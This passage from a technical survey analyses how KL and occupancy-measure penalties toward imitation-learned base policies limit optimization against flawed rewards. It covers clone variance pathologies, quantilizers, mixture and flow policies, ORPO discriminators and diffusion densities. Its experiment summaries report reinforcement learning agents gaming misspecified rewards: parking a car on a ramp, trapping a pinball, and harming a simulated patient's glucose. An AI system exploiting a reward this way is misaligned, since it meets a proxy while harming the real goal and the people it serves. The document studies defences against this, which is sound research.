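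The clone's mistakes carry over into the combined policy unless the learned reward corrects them. If the clone is imitator 1 and the KL penalty has weight 0.1, reducing the probability of Z from 10 percent to 0.1 percent requires a reward about 0.47 lower for Z than for X and Y. With a weight of 1, the difference must be about 4.7, but a single reward between −1 and 1 allows a difference of at most 2. If the reward model gives Z and X the same reward, as with an encrypted message in a picture, it can't reduce the probability of Z relative to X at any weight.

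## Experiments with cloned policies that have explicit probabilities

A Gaussian policy's network outputs a mean action and a standard deviation for each state, which are enough to compute the policy's side of the KL penalty in a KL-regularized optimizer. But maximum likelihood fits these outputs only to states in the demonstrations, and they can be badly wrong in other states.

### The cost of false certainty

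Suppose the base policy has mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 in some state, and the new policy has μ and σ. For one action dimension,

KL(π ‖ π0) = log(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ0²) − 1/2.

If both policies have the same standard deviation, only (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²) remains. The slope of log π0 at an action a is −(a − μ0)/σ0², and this slope pulls the new policy back toward the base policy's mean during training. Both quantities grow rapidly as σ0 shrinks:

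| Base policy's standard deviation | KL cost of a mean gap of 0.5 | Size of the slope at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 nats | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 nats | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,250 nats | 5,000 |

Even if a new policy has the same mean as the base policy, the KL divergence between them can be large when the new policy is less certain. If its standard deviation is 0.1 and the base policy's is 0.01, the divergence is 47 nats.

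Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, proved that the training gradient grows without limit as the cloned policy's standard deviation, σ0, approaches zero. They also found that cloned networks do produce tiny standard deviations. For a simulated hand opening a door, the network's variance was small along the demonstrated movements and close to zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as training went on. A well-calibrated model would have higher variance away from the demonstrations, because it has no evidence about what the expert would do there.

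The penalty is therefore strongest where the clone's predictions are worst. For example, if the hand slips off the handle, which never happened in the demonstrations, the clone might predict a useless movement with a standard deviation of 0.01. At β = 0.1, the penalty for moving 0.5 away from that prediction is 125 units of reward. If opening the door earns 1 unit, the optimal policy repeats the useless movement.

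### Changing only the variance

To test whether small variances cause the problem, Rudner and colleagues took a mean function that reached 60 percent of optimal performance on simulated walking tasks and combined it with a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. At these variances, a gap of 0.5 between the policies' means adds 12.5, 25 or 125 nats to the KL divergence. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the new policy learned more slowly or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

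A lower β might have undone much of this damage, because dividing both the variance and β by ten leaves the penalty for a given difference in means unchanged. But no single β can correct for a variance that is reasonable in some states and far too small in others.

In the door-opening test, a simulated hand with 28 degrees of freedom earns a reward only for completing the task. The base policies were trained on 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. They all used the same mean function, which by itself opened the door about 80 percent of the time, and differed only in their variances. With variances from neural networks, the optimized policies succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, much less often than the shared mean alone, and eventually got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, they succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

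A Gaussian process predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every demonstrated one. If k measures the similarity of two states and S is the set of demonstrated states, the variance at state s is

k(s,s) − k(s,S) · k(S,S)⁻¹ · k(S,s).

With one demonstrated state and k(s,s) = 1, a new state has variance 0.19 if its similarity to the demonstrated state is 0.9, and variance 0.99 if its similarity is 0.1. The variance rises toward its starting value of 1 as the agent reaches states less similar to the demonstrated one, so the penalty weakens.

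### Attempted cures and their price

The maximum-likelihood and ensemble policies in these experiments failed even though their variance had a minimum of about 0.01. The minimum prevents numerical overflow, but the corresponding standard deviation of 0.1 still keeps the new policy close to a poor mean in unfamiliar states. To fix this, the variance must increase away from the data.

Averaging several networks in an ensemble kept the variance from collapsing in some unfamiliar regions but not in others. Rewarding the clone for randomness left the variance high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, except in isolated regions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, also failed on the door task. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its slope grows only as 1/σ0. It did slightly better than training without demonstrations on one walking task, but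 the hand learned nothing useful on either of its two tasks.

Neural networks failed on some tasks, but on a running task with 15 demonstrations, ensembles and dropout were competitive with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process did equally well with a single demonstration.

The Gaussian process takes more computing time than a neural network because each density evaluation compares the current state with the stored data. On the running task, one epoch of training with 1,000 demonstrated state-action pairs took 16 seconds with the Gaussian process and 12 with the network. With 15,000 pairs, the Gaussian process took 47 seconds and the network still took 12. The computation per evaluation grows with the square of the number of pairs, so an epoch with 150,000 pairs would take somewhat under an hour. Rudner and colleagues leave learning from camera images to future work.

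This fix helps an agent learn, but it doesn't make a flawed reward safer. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a mean gap of 0.5 from a base policy with a standard deviation of 1 is only 0.0125 units of reward, so the optimizer is almost unconstrained in unfamiliar states. That was useful in the door test because the reward measured the real goal. If the reward were wrong, the agent would be least constrained where the demonstrations offer no guidance. A developer who wants caution there needs another safeguard, such as a rule that hands control back to a person.

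### Using the clone's likelihood as a reward

Later work ran into the same problem when it used a clone's probabilities for another purpose. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, turned a cloned policy into a reward function:

r(s,a) = α · [log π0(a|s) − log p(a|s)],

where p is a uniform distribution over actions and α sets the scale. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1 and the clone has a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 1, the clone's preferred action earns about 2.1 and an action 0.5 away earns about −10.4. In an unfamiliar state the clone should revert to the uniform distribution, so that every action earns zero. The agent then has a reason to return to states the expert visited.

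An ordinary network does not revert in this way. Watson and colleagues tried one and could not finish the experiment, because the log-likelihoods varied so much that training broke down. They instead used a "stationary" network, whose wide final layer uses periodic functions to approximate a Gaussian process with less computation. When there were few demonstrations, they also had to correct the reward during training to stop the policy from exploiting the remaining approximation errors.

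In a separate test, using the stationary network in two rival imitation methods that don't derive their reward from a clone's likelihood made little difference. That fits the explanation, since errors in the clone's density in unfamiliar states can't affect a method that doesn't use that density.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to pi-0.5, a robot model with billions of parameters. They froze the large model and cloned a small stationary policy from the demonstrations. The robot executed the average of the two models' actions. As the small policy continued to learn, a KL penalty kept it near its cloned starting point. The cloned and trained versions of the small policy are Gaussians passed through the same function, so the KL divergence between them has an exact formula.

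The optimizer therefore never needs a probability from pi-0.5. The penalty also limits how far training can move the robot's combined behavior, because the exact KL for the small policy is an upper bound on the KL for the executed action. In any given state, the large model's contribution has the same distribution before and after training, and averaging it with the small policy's action can't increase the divergence. However, the bound is relative to the average of pi-0.5 and the small clone, and this combination may behave differently from pi-0.5 alone.

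In simulation, the method reached at least 90 percent success on five of six tasks, and it raised success on a threading task from 14 to 92 percent. It was the only method tested that never fell below the original model's performance early in training. However, it made little progress on a long assembly task, and another method did better on one task. On a real robot arm pushing a cube along a track, it succeeded almost every time after about 28 minutes of practice. Training pi-0.5 on the same number of additional expert samples gave only about 50 percent success.

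Scherer and colleagues note that the method works less well when the clone is weak, and that it reinforces bad habits in the demonstrations, such as hesitation. Because the reward comes from the demonstrations, these experiments provide little evidence about how well the penalty would limit the effects of a flawed reward.

### Carey's quantilizer experiments

Carey's 2019 experiments did use flawed rewards. Carey changed three standard simulated tasks so that the agent's reward differed from the real goal:

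| Task | Demonstrations | Reward the agent sees | Real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations and, with a volunteer, produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours. The two players' separate counts for Hopper add up to 3,735, 100 short of the stated total. The pinball games came from a public dataset.

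To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recorded episodes by the flawed reward, kept the top fraction q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01), and cloned the people's actions in those episodes. For comparison, Carey also cloned the actions in all the episodes and trained a standard reinforcement learning agent to maximize the flawed reward.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Every quantilizer did better on the real goal than these agents, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q gave no substantial improvement over imitation in Hopper, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed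 the baselines is therefore too strong.

The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the real goal can subtract from the score but never add to it, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. In pinball, lowering q did not even clearly raise the flawed reward that the ranking was supposed to increase. A likely reason is the small amount of data. The top 1 percent of the 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little for training a network that sees only pixels, while the top 1 percent of the Hopper episodes is about 38 episodes.

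Carey notes that, unlike in the theory, these quantilizers had recorded episodes but no access to the distribution that produced them. Each network also only approximated the filtered episodes so, as with any new model fitted to filtered data, the 1/q cap no longer holds exactly.

The one clear success for quantilizing, in Hopper, also came from an agent that was not formally a quantilizer, because it had explicit probabilities but didn't sample from them. Players used keys to apply a force of −1, 0 or 1 to each of three joints, and the networks output a probability for each option. The agent then applied the *expected* force. If a network gives probability 0.5 to −1 and 0.5 to 1, the agent applies zero, even though no player did so in that state. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it applies 0.3, which the players' keys could not produce. Such actions have probability zero under the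 base policy, and by Carey's own theorem, a strategy that takes them has no guarantee.

### When the clone is nearly certain

Some critics doubt that a good clone leaves a quantilizer anything to choose from. A model that predicts a person very well might give one action a probability of 0.999, in which case a 0.1-quantilizer returns that action at least 99 percent of the time. Using q = 0.001 could change the choice of action more, but the quantilizer could then select entirely from the remaining 0.001 of probability, which may reflect the model's errors more than anything the person might do.

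One proposed remedy is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of options in a list or a word the person has just heard, and pool the model's predictions. This reproduces some of the randomness in human choices. But it is hard to tell which details don't matter. A slight change in room temperature doesn't affect most decisions, but it can affect whether someone wears a jacket.

The objection is strongest for single actions. In *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer*, Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues (2025) counted the peaks in a cloned robot policy's action distribution and found only one for about 70 percent of a typical run. A single peak can be wide, but a quantilizer can't move far from it. If utility rises steadily with the size of a Gaussian action, a 0.1-quantilizer's average action is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is a shift of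 less than 0.02 when the standard deviation is 0.01.

Whole episodes vary more because the remaining choices multiply. Ten independent decisions between two equally likely options give 1,024 possible episodes. Cloning Carey's higher-ranked episodes raised the flawed reward in both Mountain Car and Hopper, so the demonstrations varied enough for ranking to matter. But Carey ranked episodes that people had played, so this doesn't show how varied samples from a very accurate predictor would be.

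A clone may also be nearly certain for reasons unrelated to the person it imitates. Rudner and colleagues' networks were most certain in states where they had no evidence about the expert. Watson and colleagues found that how random a clone remained depended on when they stopped training, and that training too long left too little randomness for exploration. A developer who sees a probability of 0.999 therefore can't conclude that the person is that predictable. Testing the clone on held-out demonstrations would help in familiar states, but not in states that no demonstration reaches.

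### Gaussian-mixture transformers

A single Gaussian can't represent a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Newer explicit models try to represent such choices while keeping the density easy to compute. One of these, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' Q-FAT, is a Gaussian-mixture policy built on a transformer that reads the recent states.

The experiments compared Q-FAT with two diffusion policies, one based on a convolutional network and one on a transformer. The PushT score measures how well a pushed block overlaps its target, and the other scores count completed goals.

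| Task (highest possible score) | Q-FAT | Diffusion, convolutional | Diffusion, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (1) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| PushT from images (1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen (4) | 3.84 | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Kitchen from images (4) | 3.15 | 3.11 | 3.01 |
| Multimodal Ant (4) | 3.30 | 3.12 | 2.90 |
| UR3 BlockPush (2) | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| BlockPush (2) | 1.77 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

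Q-FAT beat both diffusion policies on every task except BlockPush, but its actions were drawn from much narrower Gaussians than the model learned. To avoid jerky movements, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues multiplied every variance by 10^−6 when drawing actions, which makes each standard deviation a thousand times smaller. If the Gaussians don't overlap, the KL divergence of the deployed policy from the learned density is log 1,000 − 1/2, or 6.4 nats, for each action dimension. The Kitchen robot has nine dimensions, so the divergence is about 58 nats per action, and the deployed policy's density at the center of each Gaussian is 10^27 times the learned one.

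A developer who used the learned density in a KL penalty would therefore be regularizing toward a policy whose performance this table doesn't report. Shrinking the variances improved performance by only 7 percent on Kitchen and 6.5 percent on PushT, so ordinary sampling from the unmodified model would score roughly 3.6 and 0.75, still slightly above the better diffusion policy. For limited optimization, it seems worth accepting this small loss so that the samples come from the same policy that the probabilities describe.

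A better likelihood also doesn't always mean a better policy. In some Q-FAT training runs, the loss kept falling on both training and held-out data while performance in the simulator declined. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting actions from patterns in recent states that didn't cause the demonstrator's choices. Randomly hiding past states during training brought likelihood and performance back into closer agreement.

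### Normalizing-flow policies

Normalizing flows can represent more complicated action distributions than a mixture of a few Gaussians. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (Ghugare and Eysenbach, 2025) uses a flow that splits the action into two halves. A network takes the state and the first half as input and uses them to shift and rescale the second half. The first half stays unchanged, so this step is as easy to undo as to apply. A linear step then mixes the dimensions, and the process repeats in 12 blocks. Sampling an action and computing its probability density are therefore both fast, whereas *RoMAN-Flow* produces an action sequentially.

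Ghugare and Eysenbach's normalizing-flow policy had 10 million parameters and took 0.127 seconds for inference, compared with 66 million parameters and 1.28 seconds for a convolutional diffusion policy. It scored higher than diffusion and discretized-action policies on PushT and Kitchen and ranked in the top two on two other tasks. On 45 goal-reaching tasks, it did 77 percent better overall than a flow-matching clone that also used a simple, fully connected network. Ghugare and Eysenbach caution that this doesn't mean normalizing flows are more expressive than flow matching, which may need a more complex network to work well.

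As with Q-FAT, the density and the executed actions differ. Before training, Ghugare and Eysenbach add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the demonstrated actions. When they tried PushT with no noise, training failed numerically. A likely reason is that a flexible density can raise its likelihood without limit by becoming infinitely narrow around repeated actions, much as a Gaussian's variance can shrink toward zero. The trained flow therefore gives the density of a noisy version of the demonstrator. To produce a usable action, the policy draws a noisy action y and corrects it:

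x = y + σ² · ∇ log π0(y|s),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and ∇ is the slope with respect to the action.

For example, suppose the demonstrator's actions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the added noise, the learned density has a standard deviation of 0.14, but the corrected actions have a standard deviation of 0.07. A quantilizer that ranks corrected samples therefore chooses among less varied actions than the demonstrator's.

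The noise also makes policies look more alike. If two policies each always take a single action, and those actions differ by 0.05, the true KL divergence between them is infinite, but adding the same noise to both reduces it to 0.125 nats. Adding the same noise to two policies never increases their divergence, so a penalty computed this way may be too small. The penalty can still be a sensible choice if differences smaller than the noise are harmless, but the developer has to decide that for each task.

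Ghugare and Eysenbach also optimized their flow policies against a reward, but restrained them differently. Training maximizes the value of the new policy's actions plus α times the log-probability that the new policy gives to *demonstrated* actions. This method needs no separate base policy, and it beat all the others on 15 of 30 tasks. But like any forward-KL penalty, it barely discourages actions that nobody demonstrated.

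Rudner and colleagues tested whether the Gaussian's density widens in unfamiliar states. Neither the mixture transformer nor the flow has had this kind of test, since their experiments measured only task performance. Both are neural networks trained by maximum likelihood, so their densities may well be too narrow there, as the Gaussian's was. Before optimizing, a developer could check this by moving step by step away from the demonstrated states and recording how the spread of the action density changes.

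## Experiments with discriminators in place of probabilities

A clone's density can be badly wrong in states that the demonstrations don't cover, so a developer may prefer a penalty from a discriminator, which needs only samples. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty by optimizing policies against flawed rewards. They held each policy near a base policy using either a penalty computed from action probabilities or a discriminator's estimate of how far the policy's occupancy measure was from the base policy's.

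### How ORPO works

The discriminator method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the same number of episodes from each.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of state-action pairs apart. Its score d(s,a) estimates the log-ratio of the occupancy measures.
3. Subtract a penalty from the reward of every pair in the current policy's episodes. For the KL divergence, the reward becomes R(s,a) − λ·d(s,a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
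4. Update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

In the χ² version, the reward becomes

R(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) · (e^d(s,a) − 1),

where χ² is the average of e^d − 1 over the current policy's pairs. Neither version uses π0(a|s).

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose that the flawed reward has correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's state-action pairs. If the new policy never visits a pair that the base policy never visits, then

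true gain ≥ (1/r) · [flawed gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. For example, with r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25, a flawed gain of 0.45 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, and a flawed gain below 0.40 guarantees no improvement. The guarantee needs the real χ². If the discriminator reports 0.25 and the truth is 0.5, the policy may be worse than the base policy.

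The exponential also magnifies the discriminator's errors. Raising d by 1 adds λ to the KL penalty but multiplies the χ² penalty for an unusual pair by about 2.7. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the top and bottom 1 percent of values when they estimate χ². They also clip the discriminator's term in the reward at limits ranging from 0.1 in one task to 10 billion in another.

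### Results on control tasks

In the traffic task, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The flawed reward is the average speed of all cars, while the real goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the policy parks a car on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but blocks the cars behind it. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the flawed reward omits their political downsides. In the glucose task, the policy doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient, and the flawed reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The base policies in these three tasks are behavioral clones. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a small gridworld in which a robot earns undeserved reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered.

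The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the standard deviation. Higher is better. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the λ that gave the best true reward.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
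| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
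| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The difference is clearest in glucose control. The action KL penalty prevented the disaster but left the policy no better than the clone (−73.4 compared with −72.6). The state-action occupancy KL penalty reached −48.9, which closed about four fifths of the gap between the clone and a policy trained on the true reward. In pandemic control, the action penalties again did about as well as the clone. The occupancy penalties did better, but the best of them closed only a fifth of the corresponding gap.

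The traffic results are less convincing. The state-action occupancy KL beat the action KL by 0.08, which is little more than the spread between seeds. The state-only penalties did no better than the action penalties, and the state-only χ² penalty did much worse. In traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues' statement that occupancy penalties consistently win is true only for the state-action version.

In traffic, scores under the state-only KL penalty also have a standard deviation of 22.6 around a median of −1.34. Four runs near −1.3 and a fifth near −58 would produce almost exactly this standard deviation, and a policy with no penalty scores about −58. So the discriminator probably failed to restrain one run in five. Multiplying λ by 2.5 reduced the standard deviation to 0.20 and lowered the median only to −1.47.

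A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't use it to choose λ, so the results at other values matter too. In glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 values of λ for each KL penalty. The action KL never beat the clone. The state-action occupancy KL beat it at three neighboring values, from 0.006 to 0.03. At 0.003 it scored −101.2, because the penalty was too weak.

Stronger penalties also lowered the score. A very strong penalty should return the policy to the clone's score of −72.6, but at λ = 0.6 the policy trained with the state-action occupancy KL scored −118.5. Noise in the discriminator may be part of the reason, since a large λ multiplies its errors. It can't be the whole reason, because the policy trained with the exact action penalty also scored below the clone at that setting, at −88.6.

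### Why visited states matter

The state-action occupancy KL is the action KL averaged over the states the new policy visits, plus the KL divergence between the state frequencies. The action penalty leaves out the second term.

That part can be much larger than the other. Suppose a patient starts healthy, and at each step the base policy has a 1 percent chance of taking an action that makes the patient permanently unhealthy. A new policy raises the chance to 2 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unhealthy state's share of discounted time rises from 50 to 66 percent. The average action KL is only 0.0013 nats, while the state-action occupancy KL is 0.058 nats, or 44 times as much. If a flawed reward is 1 per step in the unhealthy state and 0 in the healthy one, the new policy gains 0.17 per step. At λ = 3, the occupancy penalty cancels this gain, but the action penalty is only 0.004.

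The developer could make λ 44 times larger for the action penalty, but that would also suppress harmless changes in every other state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no choice of scale solves the problem in general. For any action divergence in a broad family, and any penalty that is an increasing function of that divergence, they construct an environment in which some policy raises the penalized reward while lowering the true reward. Their glucose policies behaved much like the example. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the clone did had action probabilities similar to the clone's, but the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

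### Why the penalties coincide for language models

In single-turn training, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, so both policies see each prompt equally often, and the prompt's frequency cancels from the ratio:

[p(s)·π(a|s)] / [p(s)·π0(a|s)] = π(a|s)/π0(a|s).

The occupancy penalty and the action penalty are then the same, and a language model can compute both exactly without a discriminator.

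The KL penalties are also equal up to a constant factor if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so the token probabilities determine how often each state occurs. This argument fails in most control tasks, because many sequences of actions lead to the same state.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once developers train models on multi-turn conversations or tool use. For KL, whether they differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the whole transcript, the probabilities of user and tool replies cancel from the ratio, so the penalties still agree. They differ if the developer compares something coarser, such as the final contents of a database that the model edits.

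The language-model experiment isolates the choice between KL and χ² because the probabilities are exact. Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a model with 1.4 billion parameters against a small reward model, and treated a much larger reward model's score as the true reward. The true reward was 16.94 ± 0.07 with the χ² penalty, 16.81 ± 0.27 with the KL penalty, 9.16 with no penalty, and 16.37 for the base policy. A separate model then compared the optimized models' responses with the base policy's. The χ² model won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons in every run, while the KL model won only 12 percent in one run.

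### Changing only the estimator

The occupancy penalty in the control experiments measures a different quantity from the action penalty, and it is estimated with a discriminator rather than computed exactly. The experiments therefore don't show that estimated ratios are better than exact ones. The occupancy penalty's advantage in glucose control suggests that a rough estimate of the right quantity can be more useful than an exact value of a less relevant one. The exact action penalty may also have performed worse because the clone densities were inaccurate. Separating these explanations would require estimating the *action* log-ratio with a discriminator, or calculating the occupancy ratio exactly, which is feasible in a small gridworld.

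An older study, *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019), did hold the divergence fixed. It trained policies from recorded data alone, with a penalty for departing from whatever policy had produced the data. Its framework, BRAC, estimates the same action KL in two ways. One fits a clone by maximum likelihood and uses its log-density. The other uses a discriminator instead of a clone, trained with the f-GAN bound to compare the new policy's actions with the recorded ones in the same recorded states.

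The researchers used four simulated walking and running robots, with five datasets of a million steps each per robot. For each method and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the best combination. After this tuning, the two estimators and two other measures of distance performed similarly, and all clearly improved on the partly trained policy that generated the data.

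The discriminator versions appeared more sensitive to the settings, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training two networks against each other. Updating the discriminator three times per policy update worked better than updating it once. They also warn that settings tuned for one method can make another look bad, as when KL wrongly seemed inferior under settings tuned for a different distance measure.

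BRAC therefore gives some evidence that a discriminator can work as well as a clone's density when the developer can do 30 trial runs and test the results in the real environment. It gives little evidence about flawed rewards, because the reward in these tasks was the real goal and the danger came from overestimated values for unfamiliar actions. In the tests, the robot also drew ten actions from the penalized policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value, which adds best-of-10 selection to the penalized training.

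A successor, *BRAC+* (2021), replaced noisy sample-based estimates of the KL with a formula for an upper bound. This tends to make the penalty too large, whereas the f-GAN bound tends to make it too small. *BRAC+* beat earlier algorithms of this type by 40 to 87 percent, but it also changed how the value estimates were learned, so the bound may explain only part of the improvement.

### An undertrained discriminator

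According to Liu and colleagues, ORPO's own discriminator was trained too little. In the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4 throughout. A classifier that gives every pair an equal chance of coming from either policy has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so this one had learned almost nothing. Its scores would mostly be close to zero, and so would the KL penalty.

This seems to conflict with a check by Laidlaw and colleagues, but their check was on a different task, glucose control. They plotted the discriminator's scores against the exact log-ratios of state frequencies and found good agreement. A flat loss doesn't prove undertraining, because even a perfect discriminator's loss would stay near 1.39 if the penalty kept the two policies almost identical. Better evidence of undertraining is that the loss in traffic fell below 0.2 when Liu and colleagues raised the number of passes over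 each batch from 5 to 200 and adjusted the learning rate.

If the low loss is accurate, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.59 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69, which would mean the optimized policy hardly ever does what the base policy does. Alternatively, the network may have partly memorized its 40,000 training pairs over 200 passes, which would make its ratios too extreme. Measuring the loss on fresh episodes would show which is the case.

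Liu and colleagues also proposed a different objective, called max-min. It considers every reward function that has correlation r with the flawed reward on the base policy's behavior, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If all rewards have mean zero and variance one under the base policy, the worst-case score is

r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

where m is the new policy's average flawed reward. The χ² term still comes from a discriminator, or from counting visits if the environment is small enough.

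The table below gives their results. Unseen visits are the share of the policy's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that the base policy apparently never visits. The reward scores aren't comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose base policies scored differently.

| Measure | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
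| True reward, original ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| True reward, ORPO with longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |
| Unseen visits per 100,000, original ORPO | 38 | none found | none found | 25 |
| Unseen visits per 100,000, longer training | 18 | none found | none found | 3 |
| Unseen visits per 100,000, max-min | 0 | none found | none found | 1 |
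| Training hours, original ORPO | 5 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Training hours, longer training | 10 | 19 | 37 | 1 |

Longer training cut unseen visits by half in traffic and by a factor of eight in the gridworld. Any chance of reaching a pair that the base policy never visits would void the guarantee on hidden costs, but an "unseen" pair may not be one of these. In the gridworld, a pair counts as unseen if it was missing from 1,000 recorded episodes of the base policy, which acts at random 10 percent of the time and could probably reach most pairs eventually. In traffic, a pair counts as unseen if the discriminator's score went to infinity, so the test relies on the same kind of network it is supposed to check.

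Longer discriminator training, which restrains the policy more accurately, improved the true reward in pandemic and glucose control but lowered it in traffic and the gridworld. This isn't surprising, since some of the unfamiliar behavior that a better discriminator penalizes may be good. In pandemic control, the original ORPO policy did worse than its base policy, and longer training corrected that.

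The worst-case scores differ enormously. In traffic, the original ORPO policy scored −19,600, the version with longer training −13,500 and max-min −268. These figures leave out the unseen visits. Max-min has an advantage because it optimizes this score. The score is also fragile. By the formula above, −19,600 corresponds to a χ² of about 420 million, and a handful of extreme discriminator outputs could account for nearly all of that.

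Max-min was also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. Of the nine values tested in the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher true reward than the base policy. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without knowing the true reward.

In pandemic and glucose control, Liu and colleagues found no unseen visits for any policy, but they don't conclude that there were none, because the discriminator may still have had too little training or been unable to recognize rare events. They stopped its training early in both tasks because further passes hardly reduced the loss. They describe its scores in these tasks as small, which is hard to reconcile with the original ORPO policy's worst-case score of −5.31 million in pandemic control. That score requires a χ² of about 55 trillion, so at least one state-action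 pair must have had an estimated log-ratio above 31. A pair that much rarer under the base policy than under the ORPO policy would almost certainly never appear in the base policy's recorded episodes.

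## Experiments with diffusion and flow imitators

Diffusion and flow policies can represent several ways of doing the same task, which makes them good at imitating varied human demonstrations. Unlike a GAN's generator, they usually have action densities, so in principle a developer doesn't need a discriminator to estimate log-ratios. But computing a density takes far more computation than producing an action, and training may need densities for millions of actions. Researchers have found several ways to improve these imitators without exact densities, but the methods differ greatly in how well they keep the improved policy close to the base policy.

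### Why the densities are expensive

A diffusion policy starts from Gaussian noise, a^N, and removes it in N steps. At step n, a network takes the state and the partly denoised action a^n and outputs a mean. The policy then draws a^(n−1) from a Gaussian with that mean and a fixed standard deviation σn. The last draw, a^0, is the action.

Each step has a simple Gaussian density, and the density of a whole path is the product of the steps. But many paths end at the same action, so its density is an integral over all of them:

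π0(a^0|s) = ∫ p(a^N) · p(a^(N−1)|a^N,s) ⋯ p(a^0|a^1,s) da^1 ⋯ da^N.

For a robot arm with seven joints and ten denoising steps, this integral has 70 variables. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) states that the action likelihood is intractable and that this rules out standard policy-gradient training.

A flow policy avoids the integral over paths because its steps involve no randomness. A network v gives a velocity, and the action moves from noise z at time 0 to its final position at time 1 according to dx/dt = v(t,s,x). Where nearby points move closer together, the density rises. The total change gives

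log π0(a|s) = log p(z) − ∫ Σi ∂vi/∂xi dt,

where p is the Gaussian density of the noise and the integral runs from time 0 to time 1. To find z for a given action, the developer runs the flow backward.

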